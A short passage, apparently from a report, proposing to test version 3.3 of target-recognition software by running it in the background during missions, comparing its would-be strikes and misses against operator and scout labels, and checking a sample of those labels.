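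Running version 3.3 in the background while the crew works under the existing rules would provide better evidence. The software marks what it would have attacked, and operators and scouts record what each object was. They can also list the tanks it missed, which would not appear in a record of strikes. With five different buses on each mission, six missions would provide 30 buses, one more than the testers need. Operators will mislabel some distant vehicles, and a tank that fools the software may fool them too. Someone should therefore check a sample of their labels against another source.
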